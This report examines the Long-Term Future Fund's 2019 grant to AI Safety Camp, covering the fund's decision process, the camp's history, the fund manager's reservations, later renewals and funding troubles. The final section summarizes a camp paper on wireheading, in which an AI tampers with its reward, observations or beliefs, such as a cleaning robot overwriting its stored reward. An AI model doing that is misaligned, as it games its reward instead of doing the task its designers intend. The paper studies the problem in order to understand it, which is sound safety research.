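# The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 grant to AI Safety Camp

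## The fund, the camp and what the application asked for

In spring 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave AI Safety Camp (AISC) $25,000 for its third edition (AISC3), which ended with a retreat near Madrid. Johannes Heidecke, one of the camp's organisers, received the money on its behalf. AISC is a part-time programme in which teams of newcomers work for some weeks on a research project in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

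The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a platform for donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Donors gave to a cause and let a committee choose the projects. The LTFF's cause was the long-term future of humanity, and most of its grants went to individuals and small projects.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report for the round, *April 2019* (2019), gives a payout date of 21 March. But when the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) first posted the report on the EA Forum, also under an April heading, every grant in it still awaited a final check. So 21 March is probably a bookkeeping date for the whole round, and Heidecke probably received the money somewhat later. The retreat opened on 26 April, so the organisers were very likely planning it before they could count on the grant.

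### How the fund chose its grants

In 2019 a small committee of fund managers recommended grants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that ran EA Funds, had to approve each one. For this round the managers took applications for about a month, then reopened them for another two weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000. They chose which grants to recommend by voting independently and discussing the applications. CEA then checked whether each grant fitted its charitable objectives and whether it could make the payment in practice.

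CEA did sometimes refuse recommendations. The list first posted had 23 recommendations worth $923,150, and the final list had 21 grantees and $875,150. One of the two missing grants, $20,000 to Lauren Lee for work on preventing burnout, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and CEA later declined a revised version as outside the fund's historical scope. The other was $28,000 for giving copies of a fan-fiction novel about scientific reasoning to maths olympiad medallists, but a private donor stepped in before CEA had decided. CEA's checks covered law, scope and logistics, so passing them is no evidence about whether the camp worked.

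The camp received about 3% of the round. Only three grants were smaller, the median was $30,000, and the largest, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The round was unusually large compared with the next one. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report lists $415,697 for 13 grantees, well below the surprise donation alone. Heidecke was therefore asking for a modest sum when the managers had a lot to give away. It is hard to know whether they would have approved the grant in a smaller round.

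Two of the fund's practices affect how useful its report is as evidence. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote its entry (for the camp this was Oliver Habryka), so the published reasons come from a supporter, and the report does not show how the other managers voted. The fund also set few conditions. Habryka wrote that recipients had to spend the money in some way on the project they had applied for and comply with CEA's legal restrictions. The grant did not require the camp to meet a target or report results.

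### How the camp began

The idea came from Linda Linsefors, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics and wanted to work on AI safety with other people. According to the account of the first camp that she co-wrote in 2018, she went to an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017 to look for a "multiplayer solution" to her problem, and left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to do research together. A team of five volunteers formed within a week. By February 2018 they had published a plan, *AI Safety Research Camp*, which described the camp as an "on-ramp" from interest in the field to active research.

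The organisers planned to run a small pilot in Gran Canaria that April and the full camp in July. But more than 30 people applied, and the flat they had booked held only 12, so they took over a hostel and ran the full camp in April instead. Participants proposed topics and formed teams around the popular ones. Five teams prepared online for about six weeks and then spent ten days together, mostly doing research, with presentations in the middle and at the end. The organisers stressed that the camp had no teachers and did not try to persuade anyone that AI safety mattered, because it was for people who already thought so.

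Most of the original organisers were exhausted afterwards, and some of the participants took over. Heidecke was the main organiser of the second edition, held near Prague in October 2018. AI Safety Camp (2018) advertised it as a free programme with seven weeks of online preparation in groups of three to five, then ten days on site, to produce a paper, a substantial blog post or a code repository. The organisers tentatively planned to hold the third edition in Blackpool but held it near Madrid instead. Heidecke advised the core team for that edition and raised the funds.

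The table gives the size and cost of the three editions, from AI Safety Camp's records. These records differ by about one person from the account by Linsefors, who put the number of applicants for the first camp at 32.

| | First | Second | Third (AISC3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | Gran Canaria, 12–22 April 2018 | near Prague, 4–14 October 2018 | near Madrid, 26 April–5 May 2019 |
| Applicants | 31 | 57 | 69 |
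| Attended | 20 | 27 | 28 |
| Teams | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Cost | €11,572 | €14,762 | about €20,986 |
| Cost per participant | €579 | €547 | €750 |

The records also show that the third edition received €21,980. At the exchange rates of spring 2019, $25,000 was worth about €22,000, so the LTFF grant was probably almost the whole budget. The first camp had several donors, including CEA and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research nonprofit. The grant's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it made compared with what would have happened otherwise, depends on whether the organisers could have replaced it. If the LTFF had said no, they would have had to find most of their money elsewhere, and quickly. They might have managed, since the sum was small, the camp had raised similar amounts before, and CEA's own EA Grants programme had considered funding it until the two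 funders agreed that the LTFF should pay.

The cost per head was low partly because people ran the camp for free. The first camp's figure leaves out some items that the organisers paid for themselves, and the Madrid budget included no pay for organisers. The first team's exhaustion suggests that working unpaid was hard on them.

AI Safety Camp's running list of outputs has three entries for the first camp. One is software for testing ways to stop an agent from causing unintended damage in simple grid-shaped worlds. Another is a blog post, and one author estimates that about a quarter of the work on it belonged to the camp. The third is a paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, about learning agents in situations where the outcome depends on predictions of what the agent will do. The paper is the most impressive of the early results, but it earned its spotlight presentation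 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so the fund managers could not have known about that in spring 2019.

For the second camp, the list has nine entries from eight of the ten teams: two papers, three pieces of software and four blog posts. One paper is about AI governance and policymaking, and the other is about detecting faulty reward signals. The software includes a benchmark for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, which Heidecke worked on. The organisers note that one of the posts, on how human minds might consist of several competing parts, probably owes little to the camp. Nine outputs from ten teams of beginners is respectable for a few weeks of part-time work, though this counts a code repository the same as a published paper.

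In later rounds, the LTFF funded a rather different programme. The fourth edition, planned for Toronto, moved online in May 2020, and every edition up to the tenth ran remotely, except for a small invitation-only retreat near Prague in 2022. AI Safety Camp (2024) described the tenth as a three-month online programme, from January to April 2025, in which people join projects that the organisers have already selected. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen sought between $15,000 and $300,000 for the next edition, depending on its size. Participants in Prague had rated the residential part well above the online part, so results from the remote years are an uncertain guide to what a retreat near Madrid could achieve.

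### The case that Heidecke made

In the application, which the Long-Term Future Fund printed in its report, Heidecke described AI alignment as "talent-constrained", meaning that too few capable researchers were working on it. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals their designers intend. He wrote that a significant number of young people were considering a career in the field but struggled with the first step, becoming productive on a concrete and relevant project, partly because established researchers did not have time to supervise many students.

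If that is right, the scarce resource is experienced researchers' time, and a useful programme spreads it over more people. The camp would do this by putting participants into groups with tightly defined projects in technical AI safety or strategy. Advisers from organisations in the field would help refine the proposals so that teams did not spend weeks on intractable or irrelevant questions. The teams would then work online for several weeks and finish with nine intensive days together. Heidecke also expected participants to gain collaborators, which people studying alone do not.

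Much of this reasoning, and some of the wording, comes from AI Safety Camp's 2018 proposal, which included rough estimates of the time involved. An adviser would spend one or two sessions of several hours on the project proposals and about the same on draft papers at the end. Participants would work five to ten hours a week in between. If "several" means three, a team of four would get six to twelve hours of expert attention in total, or at most three hours per person. The organisers acknowledged that this was looser than doctoral supervision, and they wanted participants to become independent.

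The organisers also acknowledged that a project beginners can finish in a few weeks has to be tractable, close to existing work and easy to divide among several people, which favours small extensions of published research over new approaches. They accepted this drawback because they were trying, at least in part, to produce researchers who would do riskier work later. The papers and posts from a camp are therefore an indirect measure of its value, since a team could write something forgettable and still include someone who goes on to do good research.

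Judging by the first two editions, the advisers are the weak point of the argument. Linsefors reports that many senior researchers were slow to answer requests for help with the first camp, presumably because they were busy. Timing was also a problem. If the organisers waited until the teams had chosen topics, an adviser might not reply in time, but if they wrote earlier, they would be contacting people with the wrong expertise.

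Participants in the Prague camp had mixed experiences with advisers. In AI Safety Camp's feedback form, which 21 people filled in afterwards, one participant described very helpful and surprisingly detailed comments from three advisers. Another had hoped for more support from senior researchers, which the admission interview had led them to expect, and a third had trouble finding people who could advise on AI strategy. Respondents rated the camp as a whole 4.76 out of 5, but the preparation phase, when advice on proposals should have mattered most, only 3.33.

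The camp may well have helped people, but perhaps more by giving them teammates, a deadline and ten days without distractions than by making expert time go further. The organisers later dropped the argument about expert time. In a December 2023 funding appeal, AI Safety Camp listed as an advantage that the programme did not compete for scarce mentor time, because it looked instead for promising people to lead their own projects.

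### How the camp proposed to measure success

Heidecke wrote that the organisers sent participants a questionnaire directly after each camp and further ones at regular intervals. They used these to measure the camp's effect on career decisions and collaborations, and they tracked what the teams produced, such as blog posts and published articles.

The published version of the application sets no targets. The 2018 proposal aimed to produce, within six months of the camp, at least three draft papers that the research community found promising, and to have at least three participants with funding or a research role within a year. The organisers reported that they had met the second target in less than a month. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, probably helped by agreeing to fund one team's further work. The target was low, since a single grant to a team of three would meet it. The camp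 seems to have missed the target for papers. Its list of outputs has one paper from the first edition, though the list depends on people remembering to add to it.

A harder problem is that the camp admitted many people who were already convinced. After Gran Canaria, the organisers counted at least two participants who had changed their career plans towards AI safety, but said many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds beforehand. If one of those others took a research job a year later, a follow-up questionnaire would record the job, but the participant could only guess how much the camp had mattered. The application does not propose a comparison group, although the organisers could have sent the same questions to the 30 of the 57 Prague applicants who did not attend. The comparison would have been rough, since the organisers presumably chose the stronger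 candidates, but it would have given some idea of how many applicants enter the field without a camp.

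## The fund manager's case for the grant and his reservations

About half of Oliver Habryka's entry on the camp in the Long-Term Future Fund's report is about what could go wrong. He usually wrote this way because he thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback. He tried to set out his real reasons and biggest hesitations, even where another argument would have been easier to defend in public.

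### The evidence in favour

Habryka had talked with various past participants and heard "broadly good things across the board". He does not say how many he talked to or which camp they had attended, but the feedback the organisers collected supports him. All 20 participants at Gran Canaria filled in a form afterwards, and they rated the camp 4.75 out of 5 on average, according to AI Safety Camp's records. The average for Prague was almost the same, though six of the 27 people there did not respond. Even if all six had rated the camp 2, the Prague average would have been about 4.1, so most participants clearly liked it.

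Habryka also had a positive impression of the people involved, though he did not know any of the organisers very well. In a reply under the Long-Term Future Fund's forum post, he estimated that checking an ambitious plan from an unfamiliar applicant took at least five extra hours, and often ten, for interviews and references. Without those checks, he expected the average grant to do net harm. The managers had about 100 applications to review. His conversations with participants may have covered some of these checks for the camp, but he does not mention interviewing Heidecke.

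He concluded from the camp's material and testimonials that it pointed people towards a technical approach to alignment, with rigorous reasoning and clear explanations. That describes the style of the work more than its quality. On the feedback form for the Prague camp, one participant told prospective applicants to expect "presentable, but not publishable" results, and another liked their team but thought its members should have criticised each other's work more.

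Habryka's last reason was that Europe had few opportunities for productive work on alignment. He called this "a sense" and gave no figures, and none of the five managers seems to have lived in Europe at the time. There were some other openings. For example, Linsefors mentions a summer school on alignment that the camp's Czech partners ran in Prague in August 2018. But a summer school mainly teaches, and Habryka was probably right that Europeans had few chances to try research with other people.

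Habryka's case for the grant lacks evidence of results. He wrote that he was "not really sure" he had observed significant positive outcomes from past camps, perhaps because he was less connected to the European community than he used to be. But he also told forum readers that he still had strong connections to many European communities, and that this was partly why he was on the fund. If someone with those connections could not point to a clear success, there were probably few big ones.

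That counts only a little against the camp, because the Prague retreat had ended about six months earlier and research careers take years. The organisers had also published some early results from Gran Canaria. Linsefors reported that, besides the funded team and the two changes of career plan, eight more participants felt more motivated or more confident about doing research. Either Habryka had not seen these results or he did not consider them significant. His case therefore depended on the camp being popular, sensibly run and in a region that needed it.

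### How much testimonials can show

Habryka told forum readers that testimonials mattered a good amount when they came from people the managers trusted. He gave less weight to a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen because he did not know how readily Cowen gave referrals. Testimonials from camp participants are different, because the participants had just spent ten days at a free event with people they mostly liked and risked little by praising it.

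Participants in Gran Canaria filled in the feedback form on the day they left, when they could say whether they had enjoyed themselves and whether their team had worked well, but not whether they would become researchers, or whether they would have done so without the camp.

The testimonials are also subject to selection bias, because a fund manager in California is much more likely to meet participants who stayed in the field than those who had a bad time and lost interest. The organisers accepted 37 people for Prague, and ten of them never came. They may have had exams or jobs, but the feedback covers only people who attended. Testimonials are therefore good evidence that most participants liked the camp, but poor evidence about whether it drove anyone away from the field.

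The same caution applies to Habryka's praise, since he supported the grant. His doubts about outcomes and worries about conflict are more informative.

He was probably not the grant's only supporter. He explained in the comments that each manager scored the applications from −5 to +5, and that almost every successful one ended up with at least two relatively strong backers. Late in the round, the managers switched to a system that let each of them direct 15% of the money largely on their own judgement unless a colleague objected, but this produced nearly the same list of grants.

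Forum readers left more than 180 comments, but none discusses the camp, so nobody publicly asked Habryka what had happened at the earlier camps. One commenter listed four grants that had drawn repeated, unresolved criticism, including the fan-fiction books and the money for a forecasting website, and the camp was not among them. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that readers approved, since they could easily have overlooked a research retreat beside a $28,000 grant for fan fiction.

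### What could go wrong

Habryka's main worry was conflict between participants. He thought long in-person events were hard to organise and that conflict at them could easily do outsized damage. The reviews he had read from past years suggested that such conflict had "negatively affected many participants". The organisers seemed to him to have thought about this a lot, but he still thought a serious conflict was the most likely way for the grant to do major harm.

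The public feedback is milder than that. Linsefors reports that two experienced workshop mentors were available in Gran Canaria to help with problems, and that everyone got along so well that they held only a handful of one-to-one talks. The Prague form, which is probably one of the reviews Habryka read, has seven answers describing trouble with another participant. Most are about frustrating teamwork, such as a teammate who was often absent or one who was hard to communicate with. One is about a roommate who screamed at night. Participants still gave each other an average rating of 4.43 out of 5.

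These are mostly ordinary irritations. However, the organisers withheld some answers to this question for privacy and replaced them with versions in a more neutral tone, so the worst cases may have been worse than they appear. Habryka may also have heard more in conversation.

His second reservation was that some participants would inevitably fail to get along with the organisers or other participants for cultural reasons. He wanted them to have another way to meet people working on alignment, but he did not know how to arrange this and asked the organisers to think about it.

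His third reservation followed from his own argument about Europe. If there was little else on the continent, the camp and the people around it might become the main location for alignment there, and if they were not good enough, this could cause long-term problems for the European community. He called it a "higher-risk grant" for this reason. The shortage of alternatives also makes his second reservation more serious, because someone who fell out with the organisers would have few other places to go. Still, in 2019 the camp was unlikely to become a permanent centre, because volunteers ran it and it had moved to a new place each time.

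Habryka also passed on two concerns from Nicole Ross of CEA's EA Grants. Ross thought the camp might put off people who would be very good for AI safety or effective altruism, either because they had bad experiences with others there or because they were much more talented than the other participants and left with a low opinion of the field.

The Prague camp gave some basis for this. The organisers had accepted about two thirds of applicants, and one participant recalled that the interviewer had asked no technical questions. Another complained of a couple of "crackpots" who did little useful work. Habryka argued elsewhere in the comments that the very best people make a hugely disproportionate share of intellectual progress. If so, putting off one of them could outweigh many pleasant experiences, but by the same reasoning a camp that found one such person would have been worth many times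 its cost.

Ross's other concern was misconduct. Bad interactions at any residential programme can lead to harm or bad publicity, and she gave sexual harassment as an example. She thought such cases were hard to handle well and that the organisers might benefit from extra support or advice. Neither she nor Habryka mentions such an incident at an earlier camp.

Habryka wrote that Ross's concerns roughly mirrored his own. Both were concerned about conflict, but Habryka had not raised Ross's other concerns, about unusually talented participants and sexual misconduct. The two had also discussed the grant with each other, so their agreement is only partly independent.

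The fund did not require the organisers to act on any of this. When a forum reader asked about a different grant, Habryka said that funders should be very hesitant to attach conditions unless they knew an organisation in close detail. He reasoned that changes that look easy from outside can be hard for good reasons, and that a grantee may do the minimum needed to comply. This makes sense for strategy but is less persuasive for safety at a residential event, where the fund could have asked the organisers to name someone to handle complaints, with almost no burden on anyone.

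### Why the LTFF paid instead of EA Grants

EA Grants had known about the camp since at least 2018, when Linsefors wrote that the Prague organisers had an application pending there. Habryka's only explanation for the choice of funder is "We decided it would be better" for the LTFF to make the grant. The reason may have been that the LTFF had just received an unusually large donation, or that it was used to judging alignment projects, but this is a guess.

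The choice probably made little difference to who carried the risk, because CEA ran both programmes. But it does affect how to read one commenter's claim that neither individual donors nor larger funders would otherwise have identified or funded 20 of the 23 recommended grants, including the camp's. This is doubtful for the camp, since another funder was already looking at it.

### Whether it was a good bet

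Habryka ended by saying he was relatively confident that the grant was a good bet. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The effects of the camp are very likely to be positive.
2. The financial cost is small compared with the expected size of the impact.
3. Therefore the grant is a good bet.

If the camp could only be useful or useless, this would be hard to dispute, because the most the fund could lose is $25,000. But Habryka's reservations are mainly about harm, and then it matters how large the harm could be as well as how likely it is. Suppose the camp does good with probability *p*, worth *B* on average, and otherwise does harm costing *H* on average. If the grant costs *C*, its expected value is

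*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *C*.

As an invented example, suppose the camp has a 90% chance of a good result worth $200,000 and a 10% chance of a bad one. The expected benefit is $180,000. If a bad result does harm worth $500,000, the expected harm is $50,000, and the grant is worth making by $105,000 after subtracting its $25,000 cost. If a bad result does harm worth $2 million, the expected harm is $200,000, and the camp would be a bad bet even if it were free. A low price reduces only *C*, so it limits how much money the fund could waste but not how much harm the camp could do.

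Habryka could reply that the "expected size of the impact" in his second premise already accounts for possible harm. In that case the argument works, but it depends almost entirely on the second premise, for which he gives no estimate. He addressed harm directly for some other grants in the round. He accepted less checking of a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis for independent study partly because it seemed unlikely to have any large negative consequences, but he wrote nothing similar about the camp.

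The camp also took people's time, which the $25,000 doesn't include. The 28 people who went to Madrid spent nine days there, or about 250 days of work in total, on top of the online preparation and the organisers' unpaid time. Habryka put "financial" in brackets before "cost", so he was probably aware of this.

The grant still looks like a reasonable bet given what he knew. Most of the harms he described would have fallen on a few dozen people, and the public feedback from two camps describes nothing disastrous. But two camps are too few to tell us much about rare events. If one camp in five led to a serious incident, there would be a 64% chance that two camps would pass without any. "Relatively confident" was about as strong a claim as the evidence supported, and perhaps slightly too strong.

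### The condition for a renewal

Habryka wrote that he would want to "engage with the organizers a fair bit more" before recommending a renewal. He said much the same about a grant to a community centre in Moscow in the same round. He set no target for the camp to meet, and he did not say what he would ask the organizers or which answers would change his mind. He was one of five voting members and could not commit the others.

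The condition fitted how he followed up on grants. He told forum readers that the managers did not have time for proper follow-ups, so he expected to look closely at a past grant when the same people applied again. He thought he would do a better job then because he would have a real decision to make. But he had no plan to find out how Madrid had gone if the camp never reapplied.

Starting with a small grant and investigating more thoroughly before the next one is a sensible way to avoid wasting money. It offers less protection against conflict or misconduct, which could happen at the first event the fund paid for. The longer conversation with the organisers would have been most useful for addressing those risks before the retreat opened in late April.

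## What the fund's later grant reports say about the camp

The organisers applied again much sooner than Habryka had expected. The LTFF funded the camp again in August 2019, less than four months after the Madrid retreat, and made at least three more grants to it by the end of 2022.

| Decision | Amount | Purpose | Published reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $25,000 | Third camp, near Madrid | Long entry by Habryka |
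| August 2019 | $41,000 | Next camp, under the name AI Safety Research Program | Long entry by Habryka, with an addendum |
| November 2019 | $29,000 | Camp planned for Toronto | Three sentences by Habryka |
| Early 2021 | $85,000 | A virtual and physical camp | Entry by Habryka, with a survey of alumni |
| December 2022 | $72,500 | Participant stipends for the 2023 virtual camp | None |

The five grants total $252,500. The EA Forum's page *AI Safety Camp* lists $180,000 in total from EA Funds up to July 2022. This equals the sum of the first four grants, so there were probably no others by then.

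Edition numbers differ between sources. The August 2019 applicants called their event the fourth camp and Habryka called the Toronto one the fifth, but the organisers list Toronto as the fourth in their records. They probably left out the August event because it had a different name.

### The first renewal

Habryka was more uncertain about the August 2019 grant to the camp than about any other he recommended in that round. He wrote that he had not received much evidence about either of the last two camps, and that there was some chance they were not leading to much good work. He said he doubted the camp mostly because he had low expectations of such work in general and had not looked at the camp closely enough to override them. He had no positive evidence that its output was poor.

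He probably knew little about the Madrid camp, because the teams were still finishing their projects and the organisers had no public summary to show him. The report on the first renewal therefore has almost no information about what the first grant achieved. The organisers instead pointed to the output of the first two camps and to several people who they thought had entered the field sooner because of the camps. They called these examples anecdotal and promised a larger survey of past participants later in the year.

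Habryka's biggest concern was now mentorship, which he had not raised in April. He thought much of the value of a research retreat depended on putting newcomers in contact with experienced researchers, and that a lack of mentoring might explain some of the problems he saw in the camp's output. He was pleased that everyone at the Prague camp seemed to have produced something, but he could not find any alignment researcher who had commented on the work. He suggested this was partly because much of it was in formats that take a long time to read, such as code repositories. He considered feedback on research direction one of the most important things a camp could provide to someone new to the field.

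The organisers had decided, independently of his feedback, to split the programme in two, which reassured him somewhat. Participants would first choose topics and form teams at a workshop of three or four days, with experienced alignment researchers present. They would then work online for several weeks before a retreat of six or seven days, and mentoring would continue afterwards. This was a sensible response to the first camp's trouble with advisers, because an expert at the workshop can steer a team away from a bad topic before it has worked on it for a month.

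The application also addressed some of the worries about conflict raised in April. The organisers named personal conflict and discouraging capable people as downside risks, and said they provided contact points on site and an external, anonymous one.

After approving the grant, Habryka discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on was about another event, the Human Aligned AI Summer School, which shared organisers with the camp. He added a note saying that he had known even less than he thought. He also admitted that he had not had the conversation with the organisers that he had wanted before any renewal. He had expected at least six months between applications, and he ran out of time when the next one came early. He learned about the new format in some follow-up discussion with them, but by his own account this did not meet the condition he had set in April.

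Habryka recommended the grant anyway because the camp was cheap, Europe had few alternatives and some promising people had attended. He also explained that many of his grants went to one of the only available projects in a category he thought important, provided it passed "a moderate bar for quality". A funder using that standard can renew a grant without having learned that the project works. Habryka promised not to fund another camp without spending significantly more time investigating it.

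### What Habryka learned from alumni

The next grant came about three months later. In the fund's November 2019 report, Habryka wrote that he had contacted more past participants and that their responses were "overall, quite positive". He had also started to think that such programmes were more important than he had originally believed. He did not say how many people he had contacted, explain what had changed his mind or mention the conversation with the organisers. The managers were short of time that autumn and kept all their entries brief, so he may have done more than he described.

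He investigated the camp more seriously for the $85,000 grant in 2021. He thought this was important because the LTFF had become the camp's "most central and reliable funder". His entry for EA Funds mostly quotes from 2019, but it also describes the new work. He sent a follow-up survey to a subset of past participants about how they had benefited, and he talked to alumni who had since done promising work.

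Some of the alumni he reached reported very substantial benefits, and none had noticed any substantial harm. As far as he could tell, they all thought the camp had been at worst slightly less valuable than what they would otherwise have done. He was still concerned about mentorship, which did not seem to have improved much. The format change that had reassured him in August 2019 had apparently not solved the problem, but he still recommended about twice as much money as he had then.

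His answer about the use of time is more informative than the ratings from the early camps, because people had to compare the camp with an alternative, and some were looking back after a year or more. It is still weak evidence that the camp did no harm. Habryka does not report how he chose the subset, how many people it contained or how many replied. The alumni he spoke to at length had done well, so the selection bias in the earlier testimonials probably applies here too.

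Habryka had also come to believe that enough people new to alignment wanted events like this to fill several programmes, so the camp was not crowding out a better one. He added that there were few similar events, so a better camp was unlikely to appear if this one closed. These are good reasons to keep a decent programme running, but they would apply almost equally well to a mediocre one. The first also holds only if camps compete mainly for participants. If organisers or funders were scarce, an established camp could still have made it harder for a new one to start.

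By 2021, Habryka had looked into the camp much more thoroughly, which was probably the point of his original condition. But he still did not report a long conversation with the organisers, and the fund had paid out another $70,000 before he did this research.

### How much a renewal can show

Each of the four renewals shows that the fund believed another grant was worth making. The renewals should persuade others only to the extent that the fund would have stopped funding a camp that was not working.

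What Habryka learned about the camp is a better guide to its quality than the number of grants he made. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he would have renewed a good camp 95% of the time and a mediocre one 70% of the time, since it was cheap and had few competitors. Each renewal would then multiply the odds that the camp was good by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Three renewals would raise the probability from 50% to about 71%, but only if each was based on fresh evidence. Habryka carried his impressions from one round to the next across the three renewals he explained, and in August 2019 he had almost no fresh evidence.

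The entry for the fourth renewal is even less informative. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list $72,500 to Remmelt Ellen for stipends but give no reasons. They covered 327 grants and wrote about only a small number of them, so the missing reasons are not a sign of doubt. The fund approved about half of the applications it considered in that period, and it raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, around the time of this decision.

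According to the same list, in spring 2022 the LTFF gave three people $2,000, $10,000 and $22,000 to continue projects that it describes as AI Safety Camp work. It also gave $125,000 to Lucius Bushnaq and two colleagues to study why neural networks develop separate modules, which Bushnaq later identified as a follow-up to a camp project. These decisions are better evidence about the camp than a renewal, because the managers could judge a particular piece of work and did not have to fund it to keep the camp going. However, they were made by the same fund, and they concern a camp held online three years after the one in Madrid.

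### Why Habryka turned against funding it

In January 2024 Habryka explained on the forum LessWrong why he had recommended against a later grant. Caleb Parikh, another fund manager, reposted the explanation on the EA Forum under Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors's *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024). Habryka had evaluated the research leads, who propose and run the projects, and was unexcited about almost all of them and their research directions. The leads seemed to him much worse than in past years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

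Habryka was not sure which camp this had been, but thought it was the virtual one in 2023. But the LTFF paid for stipends at that camp. He may have opposed the grant and lost the argument. More likely, he was thinking of the ninth edition, which was under way when he wrote. In their December 2023 appeal, the camp's organisers reported that their last evaluator had been too busy for a proper review but had guessed that he was not very interested in most of the projects, or in an area called "do not build uncontrollable AI", which was part of the ninth edition. When Habryka posted his explanation, the organisers replied by quoting the evaluator's message.

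The disagreement was partly about what a project at the camp is for. Linsefors wrote in the same discussion that she accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent case for how it might help and not too much downside risk. She wanted to let people try many ideas because she thought the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet. Ellen, who believed that advanced AI could not be made safe, chose projects aimed at stopping its development. If participants learn mainly by doing research, even a dull project may be useful to them. But under the newer format they joined projects that the leads had already designed, and most leads were not established researchers, so a funder that had worried about mentorship since 2019 had good reason to look harder at the leads.

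The camp also had more competition. SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers, received $316,000 from the LTFF in June 2022, more than the camp received in all five of its grants. Parikh wrote that when MATS began, junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research. The growth of such programmes weakened Habryka's 2021 argument that nothing would replace the camp. Linsefors argued that MATS could not take everyone worth training, and that some people could only manage a part-time online programme.

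Habryka, who recommended the Madrid grant, still felt "pretty good" about the LTFF's grants to the earlier camps. This is the closest he came to a later assessment of the Madrid grant, though he did not single it out. His view carries some weight because he expressed it while declining to fund the current programme, but he was judging his own decisions.

### The funding crisis of 2024

By then the LTFF was no longer the camp's main funder. According to the EA Forum page, by July 2022 the camp had received $290,000 from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term survival. The LTFF's share was 30%.

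FTX collapsed in November 2022. The organisers set aside $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded the money back, and in June 2023 they had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. Their operations coordinator left, and Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The $99,000 they had left from SFF was earmarked for stipends. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, had turned down a brief request to replace the FTX money. Ellen said they had not otherwise applied because Open Philanthropy's programmes did not fit the camp, and conceded that his public criticism of the funder had probably not helped.

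The LTFF was short of money too. Bergal and colleagues reported reserves of just under $1 million in July 2023, about one month's spending, and had put on hold about 40% of the grants above their bar, starting with the weakest. So the camp was asking for money at a bad time, though Habryka's explanation was about the quality of the projects.

In January 2024 the organisers announced that they would not run a tenth edition without funding. The ninth had 130 participants on 26 projects. A private donor had given €5,000, and five more people had offered $7,000 through Manifund, a crowdfunding site, but the organisers would receive that money only if the total reached $28,000. The private donor, a former participant, thought it "insane" that nobody was funding the camp. Thomas Kwa, a commenter, thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had some good reason for declining. The donor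 replied that a lack of funding was not strong evidence against a project. Another person in the LessWrong discussion, who had made a different decision from the donor's about the camp, agreed, and said there were so few funders that success or failure in raising money was only weak evidence either way. By the same reasoning, the earlier grants are only weak evidence of the camp's merit.

The camp survived, and by late April the organisers had announced a tenth edition on a reduced budget. They had planned for the cheapest version to cost $58,000, nearly all of it for two organisers' salaries over four months, compared with $313,000 for a normal edition with stipends.

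AI Safety Camp was fundraising again in January 2025, when Ellen posted *We don't want to post again* (2025). For the eleventh edition, the camp estimated that $40,000, together with a surplus from earlier camps, would pay two organisers to host 25 projects. A third organiser would bring the cost to $70,000 and the number of projects to 35. With $300,000, the camp could also pay participants stipends and host 40 projects. Linsefors calculated that stipends made up 76% of the full budget, so they accounted for most of the difference between the smallest and largest budgets. She planned to take a break from organising and stay on as an adviser.

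For the twelfth edition, SFF agreed to match donations until the end of March 2026. In January, Ellen's appeal, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, sought between $20,000 and $90,000 on Manifund and had raised nothing there yet. Up to $90,000 of matching money was available. In a later copy of the appeal, that had fallen to $50,000, so donors had probably given about $40,000 that qualified for matching. The organisers put their basic costs at up to $126,000. SFF's support is a good sign for the camp, but its decisions have not always been independent of the LTFF's. The organisers say the same person evaluated them for both funds in 2023.

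### The end of the LTFF

The LTFF closed in 2026. The managers announced in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back. One of them gave several reasons: AI safety had many more funders than in 2017, the managers had other work they considered more valuable, and some of the grants they liked best created legal or reputational risks for CEA. About $2.8 million of the remaining money would go to existing applicants and other long-term projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had started. Another $0.9 million would help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

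The managers chose not to pass on the LTFF's name because they thought its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can likewise decided that it could not rely on its evaluation of the LTFF when judging the successor. The LTFF's judgement of the camp was mostly Habryka's, since he wrote every explanation the LTFF published. The new fund also supports programmes that bring people into AI safety, so the camp could apply, but a different team would decide.

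## What happened to the participants

The 28 people at AISC3 in Madrid worked in nine teams. The organisers list a result from four of those teams, compared with eight of ten at Prague, though the list may be incomplete. The four Madrid entries name only 15 people, at least three of whom had already been in a team at Prague. The organisers planned regular follow-up questionnaires, but they do not seem to have published any results showing where the Madrid participants went afterwards.

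### What the Madrid teams produced

The only paper on the list is about wireheading, in which an AI system tampers with itself to get more reward instead of doing its task. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gets reward for seeing less dirt and learns to overwrite the reward stored in its memory. Standard theoretical models rule this out because they treat the agent as separate from its environment. The paper removes this separation in steps and identifies six parts an agent could tamper with: its reward signal, its observations, its beliefs, and the functions that produce each of these. An agent gains from tampering with a part only if that part affects its reward. For example, faking observations helps only if the reward depends on what the agent sees rather than directly on the state of the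 world.

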